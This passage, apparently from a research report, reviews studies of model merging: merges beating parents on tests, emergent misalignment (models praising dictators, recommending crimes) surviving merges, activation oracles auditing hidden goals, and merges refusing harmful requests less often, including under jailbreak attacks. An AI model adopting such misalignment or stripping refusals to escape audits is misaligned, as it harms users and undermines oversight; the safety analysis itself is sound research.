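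Their main measure of success is the Outperform Gap, the merge's score on a task minus its best parent's score on that task. The table gives the average gap over 18 financial tasks, using the best setting the researchers found for each merge. The parents here are the merges from the previous step.

| Method | Two fields | Average gap | All three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | Finance and mathematics | +2.02 | −1.25 |
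| TIES | Finance and mathematics | +2.11 | −7.53 |
| DARE with TIES | Finance and Japanese | −1.17 | −9.34 |

An average gap of two points is hard to achieve, because the merge is compared with whichever parent is better at each task. But the gap doesn't show how many questions only the merge solved. Ueda and colleagues plotted which models answered each question correctly on the task with the largest gaps, which involves calculations from complex tables. They then examined one success and one failure.

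The merged model's success came on a question about how much a company's gains on certain investments would have changed between 2017 and 2018 if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The table gives the 2017 figure as a loss of $46 million, so the answer is 20 − (−46) = $66 million. The finance parent took the wrong figure from the table and answered $5 million, while the mathematics parent made up figures and reached no useful answer. The merged model found the right figure and subtracted correctly, although its explanation first misdescribed the loss as a change from the previous year.

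Ueda and colleagues call this "a genuine emerging ability". It is evidence for combined skills, but similar models routinely find a number in a table and subtract it. To show that the ability was new, the researchers would have had to try hard to get the answer from each parent.

In the failed example, the merge lost an ability that one parent had. The problem was to find the percentage change in revenue if it had risen from $1,114 million to $2,000 million. The mathematics parent correctly answered 79.5%. The merge scaled up the earlier year's revenue for no reason, made arithmetic errors, and answered 0.81%. A merge can therefore solve some problems that neither parent solved while failing others that one parent did solve, and its total score doesn't show these gains and losses separately.

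None of these studies establishes that merging created a new ability, since at least one parent already had each of the abilities involved (mathematics, Japanese, programming and reading tables). A new ability is conceivable, because training on two kinds of data together can produce superadditive capabilities, which are weak in models trained on either kind alone, but merging involves no such joint training.

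### Merging a model with its own base

The parents in those studies had different specialties. Hu and colleagues instead merged base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found smaller but steadier gains. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, at λ = 0.5. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum number of words.

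| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Average of the two | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.4% | 47.8% | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| MATH Level 5 | 24.9% | 63.1% | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| IFEval | 20.3% | 80.6% | 50.5% | 51.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, the merge beat its better parent by 2.5 points. The gain probably didn't depend on a lucky choice of mixing weight, because all nine SLERP merges the researchers tested, from λ = 0.1 to 0.9, scored above both parents. Linear averaging produced almost the same peak score.

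On the other two tests, the merge scored between its parents, as most of the merges in the study did. But it scored above the parents' average on both, by more than eight points on the mathematics problems. The weighted-average bound therefore failed on all three tests, including the two where the best-parent bound held. Merging a strong model half and half with a weak one can weaken an ability by much less than half.

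The contrast between the tests probably reflects how the parents differ on each one. Both parents answer about half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so they can make different mistakes that averaging can cancel, as in the earlier example with three possible answers. The base model mostly lacks the instruction-tuned parent's skill at following instructions, so merging the two weakens that skill. The small gains on WMDP fit the MMLU-Pro pattern, since the parents' scores on WMDP were also close.

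Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning pushes a model into a narrow valley of the loss landscape, where it becomes overconfident, and that merging moves it back toward the broader valley around the base model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, instruction tuning raised the models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against the simpler idea that mistakes cancel out.

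Results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also suggest that a parent's score can understate its knowledge. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the 3-billion-weight model scored 32.1% and 32.8% on MMLU-Pro. A merge of the two that was 90% instruction-tuned model scored 37.8%. Such a large jump from such a small change would be surprising if the instruction-tuned model had lacked the knowledge, so the way it responded to the test may have lowered its score.

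Other Qwen merges did worse than both parents. The 7-billion-weight parents scored 29.4% and 71.4% on IFEval, while their linear merges scored 43.3% at λ = 0.3, 27.0% at λ = 0.4 and 50.1% at λ = 0.5. One merge's score can therefore be a poor guide to the scores of merges with similar λ.

### Merges that land between their parents

In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) got less impressive results from the same family of models. They used five methods to merge the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a version specialized in mathematics and, separately, with one specialized in programming. They tested the merged models on general reasoning, science, long texts and hard mathematics.

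The merged models mostly scored between their parents, but they scored below both on hard mathematics. SLERP did best and beat both parents on some of the smaller subtasks. TIES, alone or with DARE, often scored below both parents.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties of a text from the models' internal activity. Many merges contained more detectable information about word and sentence structure than either parent did, even when their test scores had not improved. Knowledge of grammar is harmless, and a model can't always use the information that a classifier detects in it. Still, the result shows that ordinary test scores can miss gains in the information a merged model contains.

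In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) tested whether a merged model can combine skills from different parents, such as doing a task that needs skills A and C when one parent has A and B and another has C and D. They trained 24 image classifiers, each on one category of object in one visual style, such as sketches of fruit. They tested merges on the 120 combinations of category and style that no parent had trained on. They also trained language models on five tasks, each in a different language, and tested the merges on the same tasks in other languages.

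Tam and colleagues tested eight merging methods and found that merged models often did poorly on the new combinations. Merging also rarely improved performance on the parents' training tasks.

In the same study's language experiments, merges that did better on the parents' own tasks tended to do worse on new combinations. A merge that seems to have lost its parents' skills could therefore be unusually good at combining them. As the researchers merged more models, performance usually got worse on the parents' own tasks but better on unseen ones. In the finance study, by contrast, adding a third field lowered scores, perhaps because Japanese text was of little use for most of the financial tasks, whereas each extra parent in the other experiments supplied a category, style or language that some of the new combinations needed.

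### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the choice of parents. Hu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, as did Sigrist and Waldis. Merging it with its base model produced a score of 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 43.6% for the better parent. Merging it with a specialist in mathematics or programming usually produced a score between those of the two parents. Sakana's parent models complemented each other unusually well, because the test required both mathematics and Japanese, and each parent was weak in one of them. Combining their strengths could therefore raise the score a great deal.

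Searching for good merge settings matters at least as much. Akiba and colleagues also merged their three parent models with commonly recommended settings. TIES alone scored 4.4% on the Japanese test, below every parent, while TIES with DARE scored 35.2%, five points above the best parent. Searching for better settings raised the score of TIES with DARE to 52.0% with the same parents. Someone who had tested only the TIES merge would have concluded that these models were harmless to combine, at least for this skill.

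A search can make up for some badly chosen parents. When the researchers added eight irrelevant models, including ones specialized in German, Arabic and biomedicine, the search still found a merge that scored 40.8%.

Choosing the best of several merges also inflates its reported score if the researchers use the same test to choose and to report. Suppose nine merges are equally good, but their measured scores have random error with a standard deviation of about one point. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Merges with similar settings tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller. Selection could still account for some of the two-point gain in the finance study, where the researchers picked the best of nine settings at each step. It cannot explain Sakana's result, because the search and the final test used different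 problems.

Publication adds another selection effect. A merge that beats its parents makes a good paper or a high leaderboard entry, while people usually delete one that fails, so published successes are weak evidence of how often merges outscore their parents. Comparisons designed to evaluate merging methods, like those by Sigrist and Waldis and by Tam and colleagues, are probably a better guide to what a typical merge does.

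But an upper bound has to hold for every merge, so a single genuine counterexample disproves it. A typical merge is also a poor guide to what a determined person could make, because that person would choose complementary parents and search for a good recipe, as Sakana did. The search requires a way to score candidate merges, and Sakana used 1,069 problems with known answers. WMDP's thousands of public questions could serve the same purpose for hazardous knowledge. Scoring the practical skills that an attack requires would be much harder.

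## What decides whether an ability or tendency appears in a merge?

An ability or tendency usually survives a merge when both parents have it and weakens when only one does. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested this on "emergent" behaviors, their term for behaviors that fine-tuning produces although nobody trained the model to show them. These matter for safety because developers may not think to test for behaviors they never aimed for. Zhou and Rodolà also argue that merging cannot create a certain kind of capability. If that were true in general, it would come close to the upper bound missing from the mathematics, but their evidence supports a weaker claim.

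### Misalignment survives when both parents share it

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, a tendency called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

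The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. The original researchers found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice.

Zhou and Rodolà used four published adapters, two for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, one adapter had learned to give bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice. All four also produced misaligned answers to general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another language model rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence.

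The researchers averaged the two misaligned adapters at seven mixing weights. For comparison, they averaged a misaligned adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, where λ is the partner's share. 100% means the weighted average of the two parents' rates when the partner is misaligned, and the misaligned parent's own rate when the partner is benign.

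| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

Across all the mixing weights, merges of two misaligned adapters kept between 83% and 96% of their parents' misalignment. They were always slightly less misaligned than the weighted average of their parents, so the weighted-average bound held in these experiments. It held by a wide margin when a misaligned adapter was merged with a benign one. An equal mix could have kept half the misalignment without exceeding the bound, but it kept only about a hundredth.

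Nadaf's finding suggests why a tendency shared by the parent models survives merging. He examined the Qwen model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Adapters trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports shifted these activations in nearly the same direction. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Averaging two shifts in the same direction leaves a shift of about the same size, while averaging one with an unrelated adapter's shift roughly halves it.

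Earlier work found a similar pattern in other behaviors. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) merged models that had learned shortcuts, which are misleading cues a model uses instead of solving the real task. Shortcuts that both models had learned mostly survived, while those that only one had learned tended to disappear. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that merging vision models also preserves shared knowledge but interferes with the rest.

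### With a benign partner, the broad tendency fades before the narrow harm

A misaligned adapter learns both the bad advice in its training data and a broader misalignment. To compare these two harms, Zhou and Rodolà also asked versions of the general questions that were set in the adapter's own field. The medical versions came with the published adapters, and the researchers wrote the financial ones. For example, they changed "I feel bored" to a question from someone who feels bored in a bank.

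Merging with a benign partner reduced broad misalignment more than narrow harm. When the partner's share was 40%, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its narrow medical harm. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the merged models retained significantly more of the narrow harm in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly more of the broad misalignment in none. The pattern was the same on Llama with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and the other on retrieving documents.

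The result does not seem to depend on the automated judge. A second judge from another developer mostly agreed with the first, and so did a person who rated 62 answers. Changing the cutoffs for alignment and coherence did not reverse any of the comparisons.

Someone who merges a suspicious adapter with a benign one and tests the merged model only with general questions could therefore conclude that the problem is gone, even though the model still gives harmful medical advice. A tester would have to know to ask about medicine to catch it.

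The narrow behavior may last longer because the adapter stores it more redundantly. Keeping a random 60% of an adapter's weight changes preserved about 30% of the narrow harm on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Keeping the largest changes preserved much more. The Qwen medical adapter kept 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm with only the largest quarter of its weight changes.

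The merging method also matters. In one comparison at λ = 0.1, linear averaging kept 85% of Qwen's broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48%. TIES also weakened the narrow harm, so it was more destructive overall rather than a targeted remedy for broad misalignment.

These experiments do not show that adding a benign model always removes misalignment. The researchers scaled each partner's weight changes to match the size of the misaligned adapter's. Without this scaling, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter removed both kinds of harm, so the outcome depends on the size of the partner's changes. The mixing weights also summed to 1, so increasing the partner's share shrank the misaligned adapter's changes. Adding both task vectors in full would not shrink them, so more of the misalignment might remain.

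### An auditing skill that came from joint training

The second example is a capability of activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed them in *Activation Oracles* as a general tool for finding knowledge or goals that a model conceals.

To use an oracle, an auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle that includes placeholders. A program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder positions, and the oracle generates a written answer.

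One test uses models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle has to name the word from activations on prompts that do not contain it. The oracle was not trained on this task, but in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading a model's internals.

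Zhou and Rodolà started with two oracles based on Qwen3-8B. One had learned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was positive. The other had learned to answer questions about a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. Neither parent found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time. A third oracle, trained on both kinds of data, found it 23.7% of the time.

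This gap makes finding secret words a superadditive capability. The tested merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best one, an equal average, reached 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words. On the yes-or-no questions, it kept 84% of the joint oracle's advantage over guessing.

### Most of the joint change lies outside the parents' span

Zhou and Rodolà explain the gap with geometry. If a and b are the two parents' task vectors, a weighted merge changes the base model by αa + βb, where α and β are the mixing weights. These changes form a plane, the span of a and b. If the joint oracle's task vector j lies outside that plane, no choice of α and β can reproduce the oracle's weights exactly.

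The closest weighted merge minimizes ‖j − αa − βb‖², the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the joint oracle's. Its change, p = αa + βb, is the projection of j onto the span of a and b, and ‖p‖²/‖j‖² is the share of the joint change's squared size that the parents can reproduce.

For example, let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and j = (1, 1, 2). The projection of j is (1, 1, 0), because the third weight is unchanged in both parents. The projection's squared size is 1² + 1² = 2 and j's is 1² + 1² + 2² = 6, so the projection accounts for a third of j's squared size.

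The proportions were similar for the real oracles, where the projection captured 37% of the joint change's squared size for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate values of α and β for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The parents' task vectors were almost perpendicular, so conflicts between them cannot explain much of the shortfall.

The way training works helps explain why joint training leaves the plane. In one step of gradient descent, a model moves its weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If each parent takes one step from the base model W, with learning rate η, then

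a = −η∇L₁(W) and b = −η∇L₂(W)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two datasets and ∇ gives their slopes. One joint step on L₁ + L₂ changes the weights by exactly a + b, which lies in the span. But the joint model calculates its next step from W + a + b, while the parents calculate theirs from W + a and W + b. From then on, joint training can move in directions that neither parent takes.

Crisostomi shows that the resulting difference grows with the square of the learning rate. This difference can be unimportant in practice. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), an earlier paper by Zhou, Rodolà and others, merging models after a single pass through their data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. That paper measured tasks the models were trained on, so the difference could still be larger for the skill the oracles weren't trained on.

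Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether the part outside the span mattered for finding secret words. The projection onto the span scored 9.7% alone, and gradually adding the part outside the span raised the score almost linearly to 23.7%. That part scored 0% when applied to the base model by itself, so it works only in combination with the projection.

### The experiment does not prove that merging cannot create capabilities

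The best merge scored 12.6% and its better parent 9.5%, so the better parent's score was not an upper bound, even in an experiment meant to show what merging cannot do. Picking the best of several merges probably inflated the gain somewhat. An assessor with a limit of 10% on this test would have passed both parents and failed the merge. "Cannot create" here means that no merge matched joint training, but a safety assessor needs to know whether a merge can exceed its parents.

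Different weights can produce the same behavior, as when two internal units swap places, so a merge could in principle have the joint oracle's skill without being close to it in weight space. The closest merge scored 9.7%, below the equal average's 12.6%.

Restoring the missing part is also weaker evidence than it appears, because restoring all of it recreates the joint oracle, which has to score 23.7%. A useful control would be to retrain one of the parents on the same data with a different random seed and measure how much of the new task vector the old parents capture. If they captured only 40% of that too, a low share would be little evidence of new capabilities. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) found that adapters trained on the same task from different seeds merge better with a special training method than with ordinary training, which suggests that ordinary retraining can produce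 quite different weights.

Some merging methods produce changes outside the span of the parents' task vectors. In the earlier three-weight example, the task vectors were (0.4, 0, −0.2) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), and TIES produced the change (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). A weighted sum of the task vectors, with weights α and β, matches the first two entries only if α = β = 1, but then its third entry is 0.2 instead of 0.4.

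Merging adapters can also produce a model outside the span of the parents' changes. Adapters store the two parents' changes as products of thin matrices, B₁A₁ᵀ and B₂A₂ᵀ (ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped). Prabhakar and colleagues point out that averaging the thin matrices before multiplying them adds cross-terms, B₁A₂ᵀ and B₂A₁ᵀ, that belong to neither parent. Zhou and Rodolà's geometric argument does not cover methods that leave the span, but leaving it does not guarantee progress toward the joint oracle, and the TIES merges they tried did no better than the others.

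They also tried far fewer recipes than a determined person could. In the Japanese mathematics experiment, a long search found a merge that scored more than ten times as high as the first TIES attempt. Nobody has published a comparable search for the oracles.

Another possible explanation for the gap is the amount of training data. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles improved both with more varied data and with more data from the same mixture. If the joint oracle trained on more examples than either parent, some of its advantage may have come from the extra data. Oracle scores are also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, without using anything else the activation encodes.

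The closest independent experiment controlled the amount of data. Nadaf trained four adapters on bad data from four fields, then one adapter on all of it. The log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 128.2 for the joint adapter and 115.6 for a merge of the four. The merge's rise was smaller than that of three of its four parents. But when Nadaf subtracted the change in the log-probability of harmless answers, the merge scored 9.2 higher than the joint adapter. The choice of measure therefore determines which one counts as more misaligned.

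As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Zhou and Rodolà's three results, or a version that merges full weights. Their experiments covered only adapters and two kinds of behavior, so they are stronger evidence that an outcome is possible in a merge than that another is impossible.

### Why other merges do combine skills

Merges that combine skills usually have parents with substantial abilities to contribute, as the Japanese mathematics merge did. But neither oracle was good at finding secret words, and it is unclear which separate skills that task requires.

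A merged model may lack an ability even when its parents together have the knowledge it requires. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts in *Position*. They trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where the spouses lived. They asked the combined adapters where a person's spouse lived, which requires one fact from each. Across six models with between 3 billion and 70 billion weights, the combined adapters answered correctly only 1% to 8.8% of the time.

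The researchers then added worked examples of this two-step reasoning, about other people, to both adapters' training data. Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, but it never exceeded 35.3% when only one adapter received the examples. The adapters still held different facts but now shared a way of combining them, which fits the finding that shared behaviors survive merging.

These gains are indirect evidence about ordinary merges because they came from Arrow, a method that chooses between adapters based on the input instead of averaging them once. Chen and colleagues prove a related result about averaging in a simplified one-layer network. If two adapters each change one fact, adding them produces a mixture of the two stored answers, and the network does not apply the second fact to the result of the first.

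This pattern does not easily explain why the merge of mathematics and programming adapters outscored joint training. It did so partly because the jointly trained model did not always write a program when the test required one, while the merges did so more than 99% of the time. A jointly trained model's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a merge can achieve.

Chen and colleagues reply that this test mostly puts larger numbers into familiar problems. They tried another test, which adds clauses to each problem, with adapters trained on problems with fewer clauses. Averaging the adapters lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from 68% to 34%, but raised that of a small general model from 5% to 10%. Merging can therefore weaken or strengthen a skill on the same test, depending on what the base model can already do.

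### What an audit of one parent says about the merge

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merge only if the other components share the audited behavior. Suppose model A gives misaligned answers 30% of the time in an audit. If model B does too, their results suggest a rate of about 25% to 29% for the merge. If B is benign and makes up half of the merge, the rate could fall below 1%. The audit of A is the same in both cases, so an evaluator would also need to audit B to tell them apart.

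Audits of both parents are more informative, but two reassuring results do not guarantee a safe merge. With a 10% limit, the secret-word test would have cleared both oracles, but their merge exceeded that limit. In the experiment with invented facts, each adapter lacked a fact needed for the two-step question, yet the best combinations answered it correctly more than 90% of the time. An audit that tested each parent only on that question would have missed this ability. It would have needed to test for the separate facts and for the reasoning that connects them.

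## What happens to hazardous knowledge and refusals in a merge?

Hazardous knowledge changes little when someone merges a base model with its instruction-tuned version, although the merged model can score slightly above both parents on WMDP. Refusal rates change much more. Depending on how the models are merged, the result may refuse harmful requests almost as often as the parent that refuses most, or less often than any parent. These results come from fairly small models, and the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from a single study.

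### WMDP scores rise slightly above both parents

For both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues ran WMDP on the base version, the instruction-tuned version and nine merges of the two. They also ran ToxiGen (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a test built from hateful and harmless statements. In this table of selected scores, λ is the share of the instruction-tuned model. A higher WMDP score means more hazardous knowledge, while a higher ToxiGen score counts as safer.

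| λ | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, WMDP | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 56.2 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.1 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 59.3 |
| 0.3 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 56.4 | 58.4 | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Hu and colleagues reasonably call the WMDP scores relatively flat, since the best merge beat its better parent by 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen. Even so, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored above both parents, so they exceeded the best-parent bound. A developer who set a WMDP limit of 57% would have approved both Gemma parents but rejected every merge.

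Results for ordinary knowledge were similar. On MMLU-Pro, the best Gemma merge scored 44.3%, 1.9 points above the better parent's 42.4%.

The merges may not have contained any knowledge that their parents lacked. The Qwen merge at λ = 0.9 scored 3.7 points above the instruction-tuned model, which is another sign that a score can understate a parent's knowledge.

### The Gemma gain is probably real, but the Qwen gain could be luck

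The merges did answer more of these particular questions correctly. Sampling error matters for a broader claim, that they would also beat their parents on other questions about the same subjects. Hu and colleagues did not report error margins or the number of questions. If they used all 3,668, a score near 56% has a standard error of

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 3,668) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

Both models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores. Gemma's gain, the difference between the scores, depends only on questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is the share of such questions, g the gain and n the number of questions, the standard error of the gain is √((d − g²)/n). If the scores were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the gain would be about two standard errors.

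Hu and colleagues did not report d, so the table tries three values.

| d | Standard error | Gemma's gain, in standard errors | Qwen's gain, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.9 points | 2.7 | 1.9 |

A single comparison is usually considered convincing at about two standard errors. But these gains come from the highest-scoring of nine merges, and a strict correction for that choice raises the threshold to about 2.8. Gemma's gain exceeds this threshold if d is 10% or 20% and falls just short at 30%. Qwen's exceeds it only at 10%. The correction is probably too strict, because merges with similar mixing weights make similar mistakes.

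Another way to deal with the problem is to fix the mixing weight in advance. Hu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 as a default. At that setting, Gemma still gains 2.4 points. Qwen gains 1.3 points, which is less than two standard errors if d is 20%.

Gemma's nine successful merges were all compared with the same parents on the same questions, so they don't count as nine separate confirmations. If the parents scored low on those questions by chance, every merge would look better by comparison.

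One subject's score could also have changed more than the combined score did. Gemma's gain is about 88 more correct answers. If all of them were in biology, the biology score would have risen by about seven points.

### The toxicity scores are harder to interpret

Every Qwen merge scored as less safe than both parents on ToxiGen. The merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3, compared with 60.3 for the base model and 82.8 for the instruction-tuned one. The gap between the merges and the base model could be due to chance. With 1,000 statements, if exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of them, even the largest gap of 2.5 points would be less than two standard errors. The gap of more than 23 points between the merges and the instruction-tuned model is far too large to be due to chance.

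Gemma's score also fell sharply, from 86.4 to 58.2, when the base model made up only a tenth of the merge. Someone who tested only instruction-following and hard mathematics would have missed this drop. At the same mixing weight, the merged model scored 76.2% on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned parent, and 55.1% on hard mathematics, compared with 55.8%.

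It is unclear how much this reflects toxic behavior. Hu and colleagues describe the test as a measure of toxic writing, but according to the documentation for the testing program they used, the *ToxiGen* task is to classify a text as hateful or not. A model that is bad at recognizing hate speech does not necessarily write it. The Gemma base model and its first three merges also all scored exactly 43.2, as they would if they all gave every statement the same label.

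The sudden jump at λ = 1 is also suspicious. In both families, the score barely changed between λ = 0.8 and 0.9, then rose by about 25 points or more at λ = 1. This could be a real threshold, or the parents and the merges may have run with different settings.

### The base model is not a safety floor

These scores do not quite support the "safety floor" that Hu and colleagues see in the base model. Every Gemma merge scored higher than its base on WMDP, and every Qwen merge scored lower than its base on ToxiGen, although some of these differences may be due to chance.

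A more defensible version of the argument is that a merge may add little risk, because anyone who wants a model without refusals can already download the base model and fine-tune it. But little added risk would not show that the merged model's capabilities are limited.

A merge may also be easier to misuse than the base model. Gemma's base version scored 19.4% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while the merge at λ = 0.8 scored 67.1%. If that merge had also lost its refusals, it could follow harmful instructions without anyone having to fine-tune it. Hu and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their results don't rule this out.

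The argument fails completely for merges of two fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can add knowledge that the base model lacks. Suppose a base model knows little about viruses, perhaps because its developer filtered the training data. One parent then learns virology, and the other learns to plan long projects. The base model's low score puts no limit on a merge of the two. Any floor would have to come from the more dangerous parent. That is the best-parent bound, which failed for 15 of the 18 merges on WMDP.

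The WMDP results are also weak evidence about such merges. A base model and its instruction-tuned version got most of their knowledge from the same pretraining, so merging them hardly tests what happens when two parents have different hazardous knowledge.

### A merge can refuse less often than any of its parents

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, an early study of refusals in merged models, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) combined general models that usually refused harmful requests with specialist models in science, mathematics or biology that refused less often. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used an automated classifier to judge whether the answers were safe.

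They chose the merge settings in three ways. The first was to try many settings by hand and keep the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist subject. The second was the evolutionary search from the Japanese mathematics experiment, guided only by questions in the specialist subjects. The third added examples of refusals to that search. The table shows the share of safe answers for merges made with DARE and TIES.

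| Parents | Manual search | Search on subject questions | Search on subject questions and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5%, MAmmoTH (science) 64.8% | 72.9% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| Llama 97.9%, OpenBioLLM (biology) 48.3% | 89.3% | 80.1% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 91.6%, WizardMath 80.0%, MAmmoTH 65.0% | 72.8% | 48.3% | 81.1% |

The three-parent merge tuned only on subject questions gave safe answers 48.3% of the time, almost 17 percentage points less than its least safe parent. With 1,733 prompts, the standard error of that difference is below two points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The merge's scores on two reasoning tests were within or close to its parents' range, so a general loss of ability does not explain it either.

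The best-parent bound therefore failed by much more for refusals than for hazardous knowledge. This is probably because the search rewarded only correct answers in the specialist subjects, so it could choose mixing weights that damaged refusals.

The results depended heavily on the recipe, although the paper's subtitle is *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. When the search included refusals, the merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM was nearly as safe as Llama and about as good at biology as the merge tuned without them. The share of safe answers from the three-parent merges ranged from 48% to 81%, even with the same parents and merging method.

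### In 2026, merges mostly stayed within their parents' range

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested 120 merges of three instruction-tuned models. They merged each model either with a version of itself trained on mathematics or with a public "uncensored" version with its refusals removed. They sent every merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed.

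The table shows how often the models complied when the researchers added a fraction λ of the other version's task vector. At λ = 1, the merged model is the other parent.

| Model | Alone | Maths, λ = 0.2 | Maths, λ = 0.6 | Maths, λ = 1 | Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | Uncensored, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
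| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

Each merge made this way complied with at most one more request than its less safe parent, so the best-parent bound essentially held. These merges were simpler in structure than those of Hammoud and colleagues. Each one lay on the line between a model and its own descendant, and no search optimized it for a goal that ignored safety. At the same setting, the four merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other.

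The weighted-average bound did not hold in a further experiment, where Ma and colleagues used another uncensored version of Qwen that complied with 68% of the requests. A merge with λ = 0.6 complied with 62%, well above the parents' weighted average of about 49%.

Harmless training in mathematics raised Mistral's compliance from 48% to 65%, and the merged models inherited the increase. The same training seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that apparent improvement to how the answers were scored. The judges had counted some answers to requests for copyrighted text as harmful, although a check found no word-for-word copying.

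The researchers then took a random sample of 50 requests and applied automated attacks designed to get past refusals. When asked directly, Qwen and Llama merges with 60% of the mathematics changes had complied at similar rates, 10% and 6% of this sample. Under one attack, the rates rose to 28% and 12%. A different attack raised Qwen's rate to 70%, while Llama's mathematics merges stayed below 25%.

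This weakness often came from the parent. A merge based on Gemma-2-9B complied with only 2% of direct requests but 60% under attack. The unmerged Gemma complied with 64% under the same attack, so an assessor who had attacked the parent would have seen the problem. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate under attack was 54% before merging and 70% after, but with only 50 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

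Ma and colleagues studied people who merge models in good faith. Song and Zheng warn that harmless components can produce unexpected vulnerabilities when merged, and someone can also deliberately prepare parent models that pass tests individually but produce an unsafe model when merged.

### Refusal can crowd out another skill

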